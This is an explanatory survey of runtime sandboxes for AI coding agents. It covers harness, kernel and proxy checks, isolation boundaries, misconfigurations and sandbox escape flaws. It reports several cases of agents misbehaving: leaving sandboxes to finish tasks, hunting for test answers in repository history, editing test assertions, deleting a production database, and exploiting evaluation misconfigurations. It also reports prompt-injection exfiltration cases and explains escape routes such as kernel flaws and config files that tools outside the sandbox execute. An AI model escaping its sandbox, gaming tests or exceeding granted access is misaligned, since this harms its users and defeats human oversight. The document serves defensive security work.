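# Runtime sandboxes for AI agents: how they are misconfigured, how they fail, what they cost, and how static enforcement compares

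## What does a runtime sandbox check, and when?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer by calling tools or by writing code that ordinary software runs. A runtime sandbox is a restricted environment for that code. When the code tries to reach files, the network, other processes or credentials, the sandbox checks each attempt as it happens and can block it. Browsers and cloud providers ran untrusted programs in sandboxes long before language models wrote code, and agent sandboxes reuse most of that technology. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine, both include a sandbox.

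A model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the shell tool, the arguments are a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers without requesting another tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*, their design for a Linux sandbox, that much of the code these calls start has never been reviewed by a person.

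### What can go wrong

Some of the damage can happen without an attacker. An agent can misread its situation and delete the wrong directory, or install malware because it made up a package name that somebody else had registered.

In prompt injection, an attacker uses text, either in a prompt or in material the agent reads, to redirect the agent against its user's intent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step asked for the machine's cloud credentials to be sent to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had pasted the prompt in personally, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect.

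An agent may also pursue something that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. The same account describes Claude models that left a sandbox to finish a task, and others that searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for macOS, cites OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Prasakis concludes that the cause of such behavior does not matter to the design of a sandbox. He assumes an adversary fully controls everything inside the boundary and asks what it could still reach.

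Better training makes all this less likely but does not rule it out. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, therefore treats persuading a model and executing its decisions as separate problems. An attacker who persuades the model gains nothing if the machine blocks the resulting action.

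The designer of a sandbox also has to trust some parts of the system. Wang and Zheng trust the harness, their own supervising process and the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out every program's requests. They don't promise to contain an agent that exploits a kernel flaw or a side channel.

### One request, three checks

Suppose a developer types "run the project's tests". The harness sends the model this request along with a description of the sandbox. Bolin writes that in Codex, the description covers file permissions, network access and writable folders. It lets the model know what to expect but doesn't enforce anything. The model replies with a shell tool call to start the project's test runner, but nothing on the machine has changed yet.

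The harness first compares the call with its permission rules, then runs it, asks the user or refuses it. According to Anthropic's guide to the Claude Code sandbox, these rules apply to every tool and, for shell commands, check the text of the command. In one mode, a second model also judges whether the command looks safe. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate Codex settings, an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask and a sandbox mode that determines what a command can technically do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found approval prompts in 15, configurable limits on scope in 16 and written policies in 14. Many of those written policies are plain-language files that only the model interprets, which the paper likens to asking the agent to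 promise to behave.

The harness's check has more context than any later one, because the harness has the user's request, the conversation and the full command line. But these don't show what the program will do once the command starts it. A command that starts a test run, for example, executes a script in the project's own files, which the agent may have rewritten a minute earlier. The command line can also mislead, because a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs. Claude Code therefore withholds automatic approval from some commands of that form. Wang and Zheng observe that matching on a program's name fails against hostile code anyway, because the code can rename the tool or reimplement it. A human reviewer works from the same command line with less patience, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 percent of the prompts they received.

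Once the command runs, the operating system checks what it tries to access. The restrictions have to be in place before the program's first instruction, so in Sandlock the new process waits until its supervisor has attached. Any process that the test runner starts inherits these restrictions. Each time the runner tries to open a file, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel compares the request with the policy, the set of rules on what the agent may access, and returns either the open file or an error.

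The kernel receives the actual operation a program attempts and the object it targets, information the harness lacked. The limit therefore holds, as Anthropic notes, even when a permitted command does more than its name suggests. But the kernel has no access to the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a test that reads a configuration file from a script that gathers passwords. Both make the same system call, and both succeed if the policy leaves the file readable.

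Linux's seccomp filters screen system calls by their number and raw arguments. They can't check a file path or network destination, because these are too long to fit in an argument and the program passes a pointer to its own memory instead. To check a destination, the kernel can suspend the call and hand it to a supervising process, which reads the program's memory. But if the supervisor approves the call and lets it continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and another thread may have changed it in between. Wang and Zheng prevent this by having the supervisor copy the destination once, check the copy and use it to make the connection itself, instead of letting the program's original call continue.

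A proxy adds another check on network connections. On Linux, Claude Code runs commands in a network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the outside. The only way out is a socket to Anthropic's proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. On macOS, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex has a mode that also forces connections through a proxy, using a seccomp filter on the system calls that open them. Because of these barriers, programs that don't use the proxy, including plain ssh and most database drivers, cannot connect at all.

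The downloading program gives the proxy a hostname. The proxy checks it against an allowlist (only listed hosts are permitted) and a denylist (listed hosts are refused). Claude Code's proxy then resolves the name and refuses the connection if it leads only to local addresses, such as that of a cloud machine's metadata service. If the checks pass, the proxy connects and forwards the traffic. OpenAI's rules for its own use of Codex allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

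The traffic a proxy handles is mostly encrypted, so by default it can see the hostname and port but not the page requested or the data sent. The program inside the sandbox supplies the hostname, and may be connecting to a different site behind the same provider. A proxy can decrypt the traffic if the programs in the sandbox accept its certificate. Sandlock can then apply rules to the method and path of a web request, though this is optional. Anthropic learned the limits of checking hostnames from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on the allowlist. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload a user's documents to that address with an attacker's access key, so the documents went to the attacker's account.

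When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the prompt. Output from a failing test can contain an injected instruction, which may influence the next tool call even if the run passed every sandbox check. Claude Code and Cowork have proxies that can inspect tool output before it reaches the model.

Only commands run through the shell go through all three checks. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading and editing files are subject only to permission rules. The sandbox also doesn't cover local servers that supply extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Codex has the same boundary, and Bolin writes that MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. A user who wants to sandbox everything together can run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests.

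File and network limits also depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read. A command with unrestricted file access can gain network access by altering a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

### The boundaries and the kernels beneath them

Every isolation mechanism stops a program when the program requests something outside its own memory. The mechanisms differ in which software handles that request. This software is part of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

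The lightest sandboxes run the command as an ordinary process on the host's kernel and restrict what the kernel lets it do. On Linux, they combine several mechanisms. Namespaces give a process its own version of a resource, such as the file system, the list of running processes or the network, and the process cannot access anything missing from that version. Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, sets up namespaces without administrator rights. Landlock, which doesn't need namespaces, lets a process permanently give up access to all files outside certain paths. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports and signals between processes. Landlock doesn't cover UDP traffic, so Sandlock sends it through the supervisor. Seccomp blocks whole categories of system calls. On macOS, a single system, Seatbelt, handles most of these restrictions. The harness starts the command with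 a profile of rules, which the macOS kernel enforces.

A container also uses namespaces, along with a packaged file system and control groups, which cap memory and processor time. It looks like a separate machine from the inside, but its system calls go to the host's kernel, so code in the container can try to exploit flaws in that kernel.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux: it answers the sandboxed code's system calls and makes a narrower set of requests to the host. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers during a chat. The imitation is imperfect, and Wang and Zheng mention build tools, which often rely on fine details of system calls, as a source of trouble.

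A virtual machine goes further and gives the code a real kernel of its own. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly; the best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service. An agent that takes over the guest kernel must still get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that emulates the guest's hardware, to reach the host. Cowork uses a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if the agent had administrator rights inside the machine.

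WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, and restricted interpreters put the sandbox boundary inside a language runtime. Code in a WebAssembly module cannot make system calls directly, and the only outside functions it can call are those the surrounding program provides. Capability types apply the same idea to source code. These runtimes suit short calculations and small scripts better than test suites, which typically start compilers and other processes.

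| Boundary | Mechanism | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Linux process restrictions | Namespaces, Landlock, seccomp | Host kernel; the program that sets the rules; any supervisor |
| macOS process restrictions | Seatbelt profile | macOS kernel; the program that writes the profile |
| Container | Namespaces, control groups, packaged file system | Host kernel; container runtime |
| gVisor | User-space kernel that answers system calls | gVisor; host kernel beneath it |
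| MicroVM | Separate guest kernel on virtual hardware | Virtual machine monitor; hypervisor; processor |
| WebAssembly or restricted interpreter | Runtime that offers only chosen functions | The runtime; the functions it offers; host kernel beneath |

The rows can be ranked only in part. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but he declines to rank Seatbelt because its place depends on the threat model and deserves a separate study. Stronger boundaries also usually take longer to start. The table leaves out the parts that every product adds for itself, above all the proxy and the harness. Anthropic's experience suggests that these deserve the most suspicion, because gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machines held up, while the allowlist proxy the company wrote itself let the documents out.

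A sandbox's protection also depends on whether the harness runs inside or outside it. In Claude Code, the harness runs outside and controls whether each command is sandboxed, so a prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause a command to run unprotected. Cowork's first version ran the harness inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from the sandbox. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, a change it judges to have reduced security only slightly.

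### The demands on a reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for such checks decades before AI agents. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the reference monitor, a mechanism that authorises requests from subjects, such as processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, is the classical source for its three requirements. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify.

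The kernel comes closest to being always invoked, because a process has no other way to open a file or a connection. The proxy is always invoked for network traffic only if the operating system blocks every other route to the network. Every tool call passes through the harness, but the actions a program takes once it is running bypass it.

Tampering is a practical risk because harnesses read part of their configuration from the project folder, which the agent is allowed to edit. A command that edited those files might grant itself permissions or plant code for the harness to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files and to shell start-up files, even inside folders that are otherwise writable. Codex keeps its own configuration folder and the project's Git data read-only.

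Agent sandboxes do worst on the requirement that the enforcing code be small enough to verify. A determined reviewer could read Sandlock's 7,000 or so lines of code, but Sandlock also relies on the whole Linux kernel, which is too large for anyone to review. This is part of the case for a microVM, which gives the code inside it a smaller target to attack. A classifier in the harness cannot meet the requirement at all, because it is a statistical model with some error rate and nobody can prove that it will refuse a given action.

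A monitor also needs a good policy to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommended starting with no access and adding permissions, which is the case for allowlists over denylists. It also set out the principle of least privilege, which *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on the paper, paraphrases as giving each party the privileges it legitimately needs and no others.

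A sandbox policy is hard to fit to an agent because someone has to write it before the agent has decided what to run. For example, the agent may have to install a project's dependencies before it can run the tests. Installation needs network access and write access to the dependency folder, but the tests may need neither, so a single policy for both steps is either too broad for the tests or too narrow for the installation. Wang and Zheng let the harness tighten the rules during the run, when the test runner starts. They call the rules they fix in advance "static", but the kernel still applies those rules to each access while the code is running.

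Unlike a runtime sandbox, static enforcement accepts or rejects an agent's code or plan as a whole before any of it runs. The check has to happen after the model writes the code, and it has to be repeated for every new program.

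## How are agent sandboxes misconfigured?

A misconfiguration is a setting that grants more access than its author intended. The sandbox is working as built when it allows this access, so nothing in its logs looks wrong. Researchers have given these mistakes little attention. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy.

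*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from everyday use. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts.) The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

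A report could have several causes. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review of approval requests to 105. Within the harness group, 130 reports involved a fixed policy that was too loose or too tight for the task, and 41 involved a sandbox that blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed. These counts are a fair guide to which settings cause trouble, but they can't be turned into failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report, and people are more likely to report a wiped disk than a leak that is hard to notice.

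### Files and credentials

The usual mistake with readable paths is to leave the whole home directory open, which exposes SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser data. People do this because compilers, package managers and editors keep files in many places there, and listing them all takes trial and error. Reading also seems harmless because it changes nothing. The fix is to allow only the project folder and the tool directories that the task needs, although some tasks will then fail until somebody adds a missing path.

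People tend to make the whole project folder writable, even though some files in it are harder to replace than others. Zhong and colleagues found that the built-in editing tools of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor can write anywhere in the project by default. In their reports, agents with this access overwrote credential files and discarded uncommitted work. Narrower write access helps, but an agent that edits code must be able to damage some of it, so the user also needs a way to undo changes. Git can undo only some of them, because it skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and an agent with write access can delete the Git history.

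YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response, saves an agent's edits in a separate store and leaves the original files unchanged. The agent sees the edited versions. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user accepts or rejects the changes, and the agent cannot accept them. Because nobody can undo a read, YoloFS pauses sensitive reads and asks the user about the particular path.

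The researchers gave agents using YoloFS 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user less often. YoloFS's designers ran these tests themselves, and the system protects only files.

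Many users try to protect files by forbidding commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 command denylists published on GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them, depending on the file operation, missed at least one command that could perform an operation they were meant to stop. A rule attached to the file's path avoids the problem, because the kernel applies it no matter which program makes the request.

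Credentials often reach the agent through environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the program that starts it. Developers store access keys in these variables because many tools read keys from there. If the harness starts the sandbox with the developer's full environment, the agent's code has the keys as soon as it runs, and restricting file access doesn't remove them.

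The fix is to start with an empty environment and add variables by name. If the agent needs an outside service, a proxy can hold the key and attach it to approved requests. A key that has to be inside the sandbox should be made for the task, with few permissions and an early expiry date. Leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues counted.

### Network destinations and host controls

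Developers commonly open the sandbox's network access when a package installation fails, then forget to close it. A subtler mistake is to allow a whole domain when the agent needs only one service on it. If anyone can open an account on that domain, as on most storage and code-hosting sites, an attacker can use an account there to receive data from the sandbox. The Cowork leak described earlier happened this way.

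A safer policy is an allowlist of exact hosts. Whoever writes the list has to check whether the agent needs each host and who could receive data through it. A setting may also not cover every route out of the machine, so somebody should test it by trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before relying on it.

The most dangerous misconfiguration is probably giving the sandbox access to the host's control interfaces. A container engine such as Docker accepts commands through a control socket, a local connection point that lets programs start and configure containers. Developers pass this socket into the sandbox so that tests can start a database or build a container image. But the engine usually has administrator rights on the host and will attach the host's files to a new container on request, so an agent with access to the socket can effectively control the host. Privileged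 mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions, has a similar effect, as does sharing a writable folder from a sensitive part of the host.

Developers choose these settings because the alternatives take more work. The harness can instead start the database outside the sandbox and give the tests access only to that database. An agent that has to build containers can have its own container engine inside a virtual machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) introduced a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench and found that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common misconfigurations.

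### Editable settings and missing sandboxes

Claude Code and Codex protect their own configuration files from sandboxed commands (see the previous section), but policy authors tend to overlook other programs that take instructions from the project folder. A file there can make an editor, a build system or Git run code or relax a protection. Teams keep these files in the project so that everyone shares the same settings, but the agent can then edit them too. Three reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection describe agents that changed an editor's security settings.

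These files should be read-only to the agent, and the sandbox policy should be stored outside the project. The harness should ignore a downloaded project's settings until the user decides to trust them. Rashidi lists two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, that let a project's contents take effect before that decision. Those were software bugs, but careless configuration can produce the same result.

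Sometimes the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing or the machine disables a kernel feature it needs. The harness must then either refuse to run commands or run them unprotected. Running them lets the developer keep working, but the developer may miss a one-line warning in the output. The fix is to stop and report the problem, although this can make the product unusable, as Anthropic found when Cowork stopped working entirely whenever its virtual machine failed to start.

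More often, the sandbox starts normally but blocks something a command needs. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses. Codex and Cursor turn the sandbox on by default but offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leave it off until the user enables it, and OpenCode has no sandbox. The researchers observed that repeated offers to rerun commands push users to disable the sandbox altogether. Adding the missing path or host to the policy takes longer the first time, but the command then works inside the sandbox.

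### A policy for fixing failing tests

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix failing tests in a web application. The tests need a database and packages from a public registry. The developer writes a six-line policy, and four of the lines contain a mistake.

| Setting | First draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | Compilers, installed packages and the project folder, except its file of secrets | Unchanged |
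| Writable paths | The whole project folder | Application code, dependency folder and a temporary folder |
| Environment | Everything in the developer's shell | The program search path, language settings and a password for the test database |
| Network | Any host | The package registry during installation; the test database during tests |
| Host control interfaces | The container engine's socket | None |
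| Sandbox cannot start | Stop and report | Unchanged |

The developer gave the agent write access to the whole project because the bug could be anywhere. This also lets the agent make a failing test pass by weakening the test. In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents changed a test's assertions, the statements that check a result, when they should have fixed the code. The corrected line lets the agent read tests, configuration files and Git data but not edit them. If a test is wrong, the agent has to say so and leave the edit to the developer, who also makes the commit.

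Passing the full environment to the agent let the tests run on the first attempt, but it also gave the agent a cloud key and a package-publishing token that the tests don't use. The corrected line names each variable to pass. It still includes one password, which is for a database containing only invented records.

The developer wrote the network line after an installation failed, allowing every host even though the installer needed only the registry. The corrected policy separates installation from testing, and the harness starts the tests in a new process with the tighter rules. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so the database password should not be available then.

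Finally, the tests used the container engine to start their database. In the corrected version, the harness starts the database before the agent begins, and the tests connect to it over the network. A new test that needs a second database will fail until the developer adds one, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

Before the first session, the developer can test the policy by trying actions it should block, such as reading a private file in the home directory, editing a test file and connecting to an unlisted host. If any of these succeeds, either a line of the policy is wrong or the sandbox is not running.

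### Permissions that accumulate

A policy that starts out narrow may widen over time. When a rule blocks an action, many harnesses offer to allow it once, for the rest of the session or permanently. Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation, as of April 2026, of the 21 production systems in their study and concluded that these grants accumulate because the systems have no principled way to shrink them. They name two partial exceptions, Cursor's policy for administrators and the agent OpenClaw.

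Wang and colleagues found no routine way to narrow permissions, such as a notice that the accumulated grants have become broad or a means of tightening the sandbox during a session. However, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and report that users can modify their permission policies over time. A user who remembers an old permission may therefore be able to remove it by hand.

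Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task. They trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production systems. The incident supports their warning about broad permissions, but it is weaker evidence that permissions widen gradually, because a single bad setting at the outset would have had the same result.

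Some of the underlying kernel mechanisms prevent permissions from widening while a command runs. Landlock's restrictions are permanent for the process, and Bubblewrap fixes the set of visible files when a command starts. Permissions widen between commands because the harness stores the user's answers and starts the next command under a looser policy. The harness could instead return to the original policy at the start of every session. Rashidi describes a research system, PORTICO, that goes further: it grants a permission for a single subtask and withdraws it as soon as that subtask ends.

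### When a guard and a sandbox conflict

Two protections can each enforce their rules correctly and still combine into a policy that nobody wanted. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) built an example around a coding agent that has to upload a status report. A guard, which checks each tool call before the harness runs it, permits requests to the approved upload service. The sandbox has no network connection, so the harness sends approved requests itself, from outside the sandbox.

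An attacker then hides an instruction in a file the agent reads, telling the agent to add a secret key to the report. The guard checks the destination and approves the request. The harness sends the request directly, bypassing the sandbox's network block, and the key arrives with the report.

Both components worked as specified. The guard could have inspected the contents of the request, but its rule covered only the destination. The sandbox's safety depended on nothing being able to leave it, but the harness's delivery service provided a way out. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

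Singh and Srinivasa ran 410 trials in two sets, using one small model, planted secrets and their own tasks. They measured harm by checking which files had changed and what data had reached two test servers, ignoring the protections' logs. With the sandbox alone, no attack caused observable harm. But harmless tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, and every failure was a blocked upload. Adding the guard and the delivery service restored the uploads but also let the secrets through.

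The next version of the delivery service refused any request that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless tasks still succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got past the check by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

A stricter rule specified exactly what the report could contain. It stopped the attack in both runs, but it also refused a harmless report both times because of formatting differences. When the researchers made the rule ignore those differences, it accepted the harmless report and still refused the attack. This approach suits reports with a fixed structure and would be hard to apply to free text. The experiments are too small to show how often such conflicts occur in practice, but they do show that a request to an approved destination can be unsafe.

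### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, and they run these tests in sandboxes that should have no route to real targets. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of these sandboxes had been connected to the internet by mistake. Both companies had used environments from Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations.

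According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection. A model that found the connection therefore had reason to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

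In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. It involved the same partner and another connection left open by mistake. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Meta gave fewer details. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cause, and *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) adds that Meta was investigating the incident.

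In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused the external evaluations and resumed them under new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, the model under test should also look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. This test should take place with the internet disconnected, under close human supervision and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

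Prompts must now state which targets and actions are in scope for the test. Anthropic asks evaluators to write these limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet, rather than claiming that it has no access. If a setting is wrong and the model does have access, the claim is false but the instruction still applies. A monitor checks each run against this scope, and if the model exceeds it, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the tool call before it runs.

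The check before each evaluation addresses the cause most directly, because one attempted connection from inside the sandbox could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had used. None had led to a compromise of outside systems, and the company was still fixing them at the end of August.

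## How can a correctly configured sandbox fail?

An agent can escape a sandbox even if every setting is right, because the policy relies on software that the policy's author did not write. The author assumes that the kernel or virtual machine monitor has no exploitable flaw, and that the program will use the same object the sandbox checked. The author also assumes that programs outside the sandbox treat its output as data, and that a permitted service gives the agent no access beyond the service itself. If any of these assumptions is false, agent code may gain access that the policy should have refused.

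Researchers have found such flaws in leading products. Pwn2Own, a contest that rewards people for demonstrating new vulnerabilities, added a category for coding agents at its 2026 event in Berlin. According to Rashidi, the rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model and attacks that needed a mode without permission checks, so each entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendor already knew about.

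### A flaw in the kernel or virtual machine monitor

A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may give the agent control of the host's files and credentials, and of every other container on the machine. Ghosh (2026) identifies this weakness of containers in *Tracekit Box*, which describes a design that gives each agent job its own microVM.

An agent that exploits a flaw in gVisor's substitute kernel gains whatever access that kernel has. To control the host, the agent would normally need a second flaw, in the host's own kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites published vulnerabilities in the substitute kernel's network code.

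In a microVM, an agent that takes over the guest kernel can read everything inside the virtual machine and switch off any restriction that kernel was enforcing, but it does not yet control the host. A virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker emulates only a few devices, so it offers much less to attack than a full kernel.

| Boundary | What a flaw in the first kernel exposes | What the agent still needs to control the host |
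|---|---|---|
| Container | The host and all its containers | Nothing |
| gVisor | The sandbox and whatever gVisor's process may access | A flaw in the host kernel, within reach of gVisor's narrower set of calls |
| MicroVM | Everything inside the guest | A flaw in the monitor, hypervisor or processor |

The software that sets up a boundary can also have flaws. One example, which Rashidi checked against the US National Vulnerability Database, is CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. runc leaked a file descriptor, a process's handle to an open file or directory. The descriptor referred to a directory on the host, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's files. runc's developers have since patched the flaw. If the container had been running inside a microVM, the leaked directory would have belonged to the guest.

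A virtual machine protects the host's files only if the guest can't reach them. In the Claude Cowork finding of July 2026, a flaw in the guest kernel gave the agent access to a shared connection to the Mac's files. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that Anthropic issued no direct fix, although the next version runs in the cloud by default. The finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in May that its hypervisors were dependable, because the agent got out through the shared files. A designer should assume that the agent will eventually control the guest kernel, and should share only the files that the agent is allowed to access.

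Patching removes known flaws, and seccomp filters help with unknown ones by blocking system calls the agent doesn't need. Running each job in a separate microVM also limits what an agent can find after taking over a guest. The code that surrounds a sandbox can have flaws of its own, even when its author expects an attack. Ghosh's host software treats every message from the guest as hostile, so it limits message size, parses messages strictly and checks any file paths they contain. Automated tests with malformed input still found nine bugs in this and other parts of Ghosh's system, all since fixed.

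### The gap between check and use

Programs refer to most objects by name, such as a file path or hostname. A sandbox can fail if the name comes to refer to a different object after the sandbox checks it and before the program uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

Suppose a policy permits access to object A and forbids access to object B:

| Time | Event | Object the name refers to |
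|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's code asks to use an object by name | A |
| 2 | The sandbox looks up the name and approves the request | A |
| 3 | Another process changes what the name refers to | B |
| 4 | The system looks up the name again and carries out the request | B |

The sandbox's check was correct at time 2, and its log shows an approved request for a permitted name, yet the agent has gained access to B. A faster check would shorten the gap, but hostile code can keep trying until the change falls inside it.

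The usual fix is to look up the name once and keep the result. Ghosh's proxy resolves a hostname on the host, checks the address and connects to that address. Sandlock's supervisor also uses its own copy of the destination it checked. For a file, the sandbox can open it once, check what it opened and pass the open file to the program.

A file link inside a permitted folder can also lead to a file outside it, so a sandbox that checks the path before following its links may approve access to that file. Anthropic advises developers to follow the links first. The sandbox must then use the file it found, because an agent that can edit the folder could change the link after the check.

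A check can also examine too little of what the program will use. Codex let some commands run without approval because their names suggested that they only read data, but one of them, a Git command, could do more with certain arguments. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0. They recommend judging the complete command, including its arguments, its working directory and the configuration it will load.

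Claude Code took some actions before the relevant check had finished. It asks whether the user trusts a newly opened project, but it used to read the project's settings during startup, before asking. Rashidi summarizes the National Vulnerability Database entries for two of the resulting flaws. In versions before 1.0.111, CVE-2025-59536 allowed a project's code to run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. CVE-2026-21852, fixed in version 2.0.65, allowed a malicious project to send out data, including Anthropic access keys, before the user had confirmed trust. Anthropic describes the fix for such flaws as waiting for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

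The gap between check and use can also last for weeks. A user may approve a remote tool when installing it, but the tool's operator can change its behavior at any time afterwards. Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a local tool and pin its version, but can't do either with a remote one. Rashidi argues that researchers have treated attacks through MCP tools and check-to-use flaws as separate subjects, although both involve a system acting on a check that may be out of date.

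Agents can create these gaps through their choice of tool calls, for example by checking a file in one step and changing it several steps later. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks, to study such cases. Their combined countermeasures reduced the share of executed trajectories (sequences of agent actions) with a flaw from 12 to 8 percent, but with so few tasks, the improvement may amount to only a handful of runs. A sandbox that performs the check and the operation as a single step removes the gap for that operation, regardless of which tool calls the agent chooses.

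### Files that other programs act on

Most coding agents are allowed to write to the project folder but not to the rest of the machine. This protects the machine only if programs outside the sandbox treat the project's files as data, which many developer tools don't do. For example, a code editor may look for a Python interpreter in the folder and start the one it finds, and a Git extension may run a helper program named in the project's Git configuration.

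The escape has two stages. First, the agent writes a file in a folder where the policy permits writing, so the sandbox allows it. Later, possibly after the agent has finished its work, a program outside the sandbox reads the file and starts whatever the file specifies, with the developer's full permissions and outside the sandbox's control.

Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar found escapes and similar bypasses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In one Cursor flaw, the agent could change a project's Python interpreter, and an extension outside the sandbox then ran it while looking for available interpreters. In another, Cursor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write. The vendor has fixed both.

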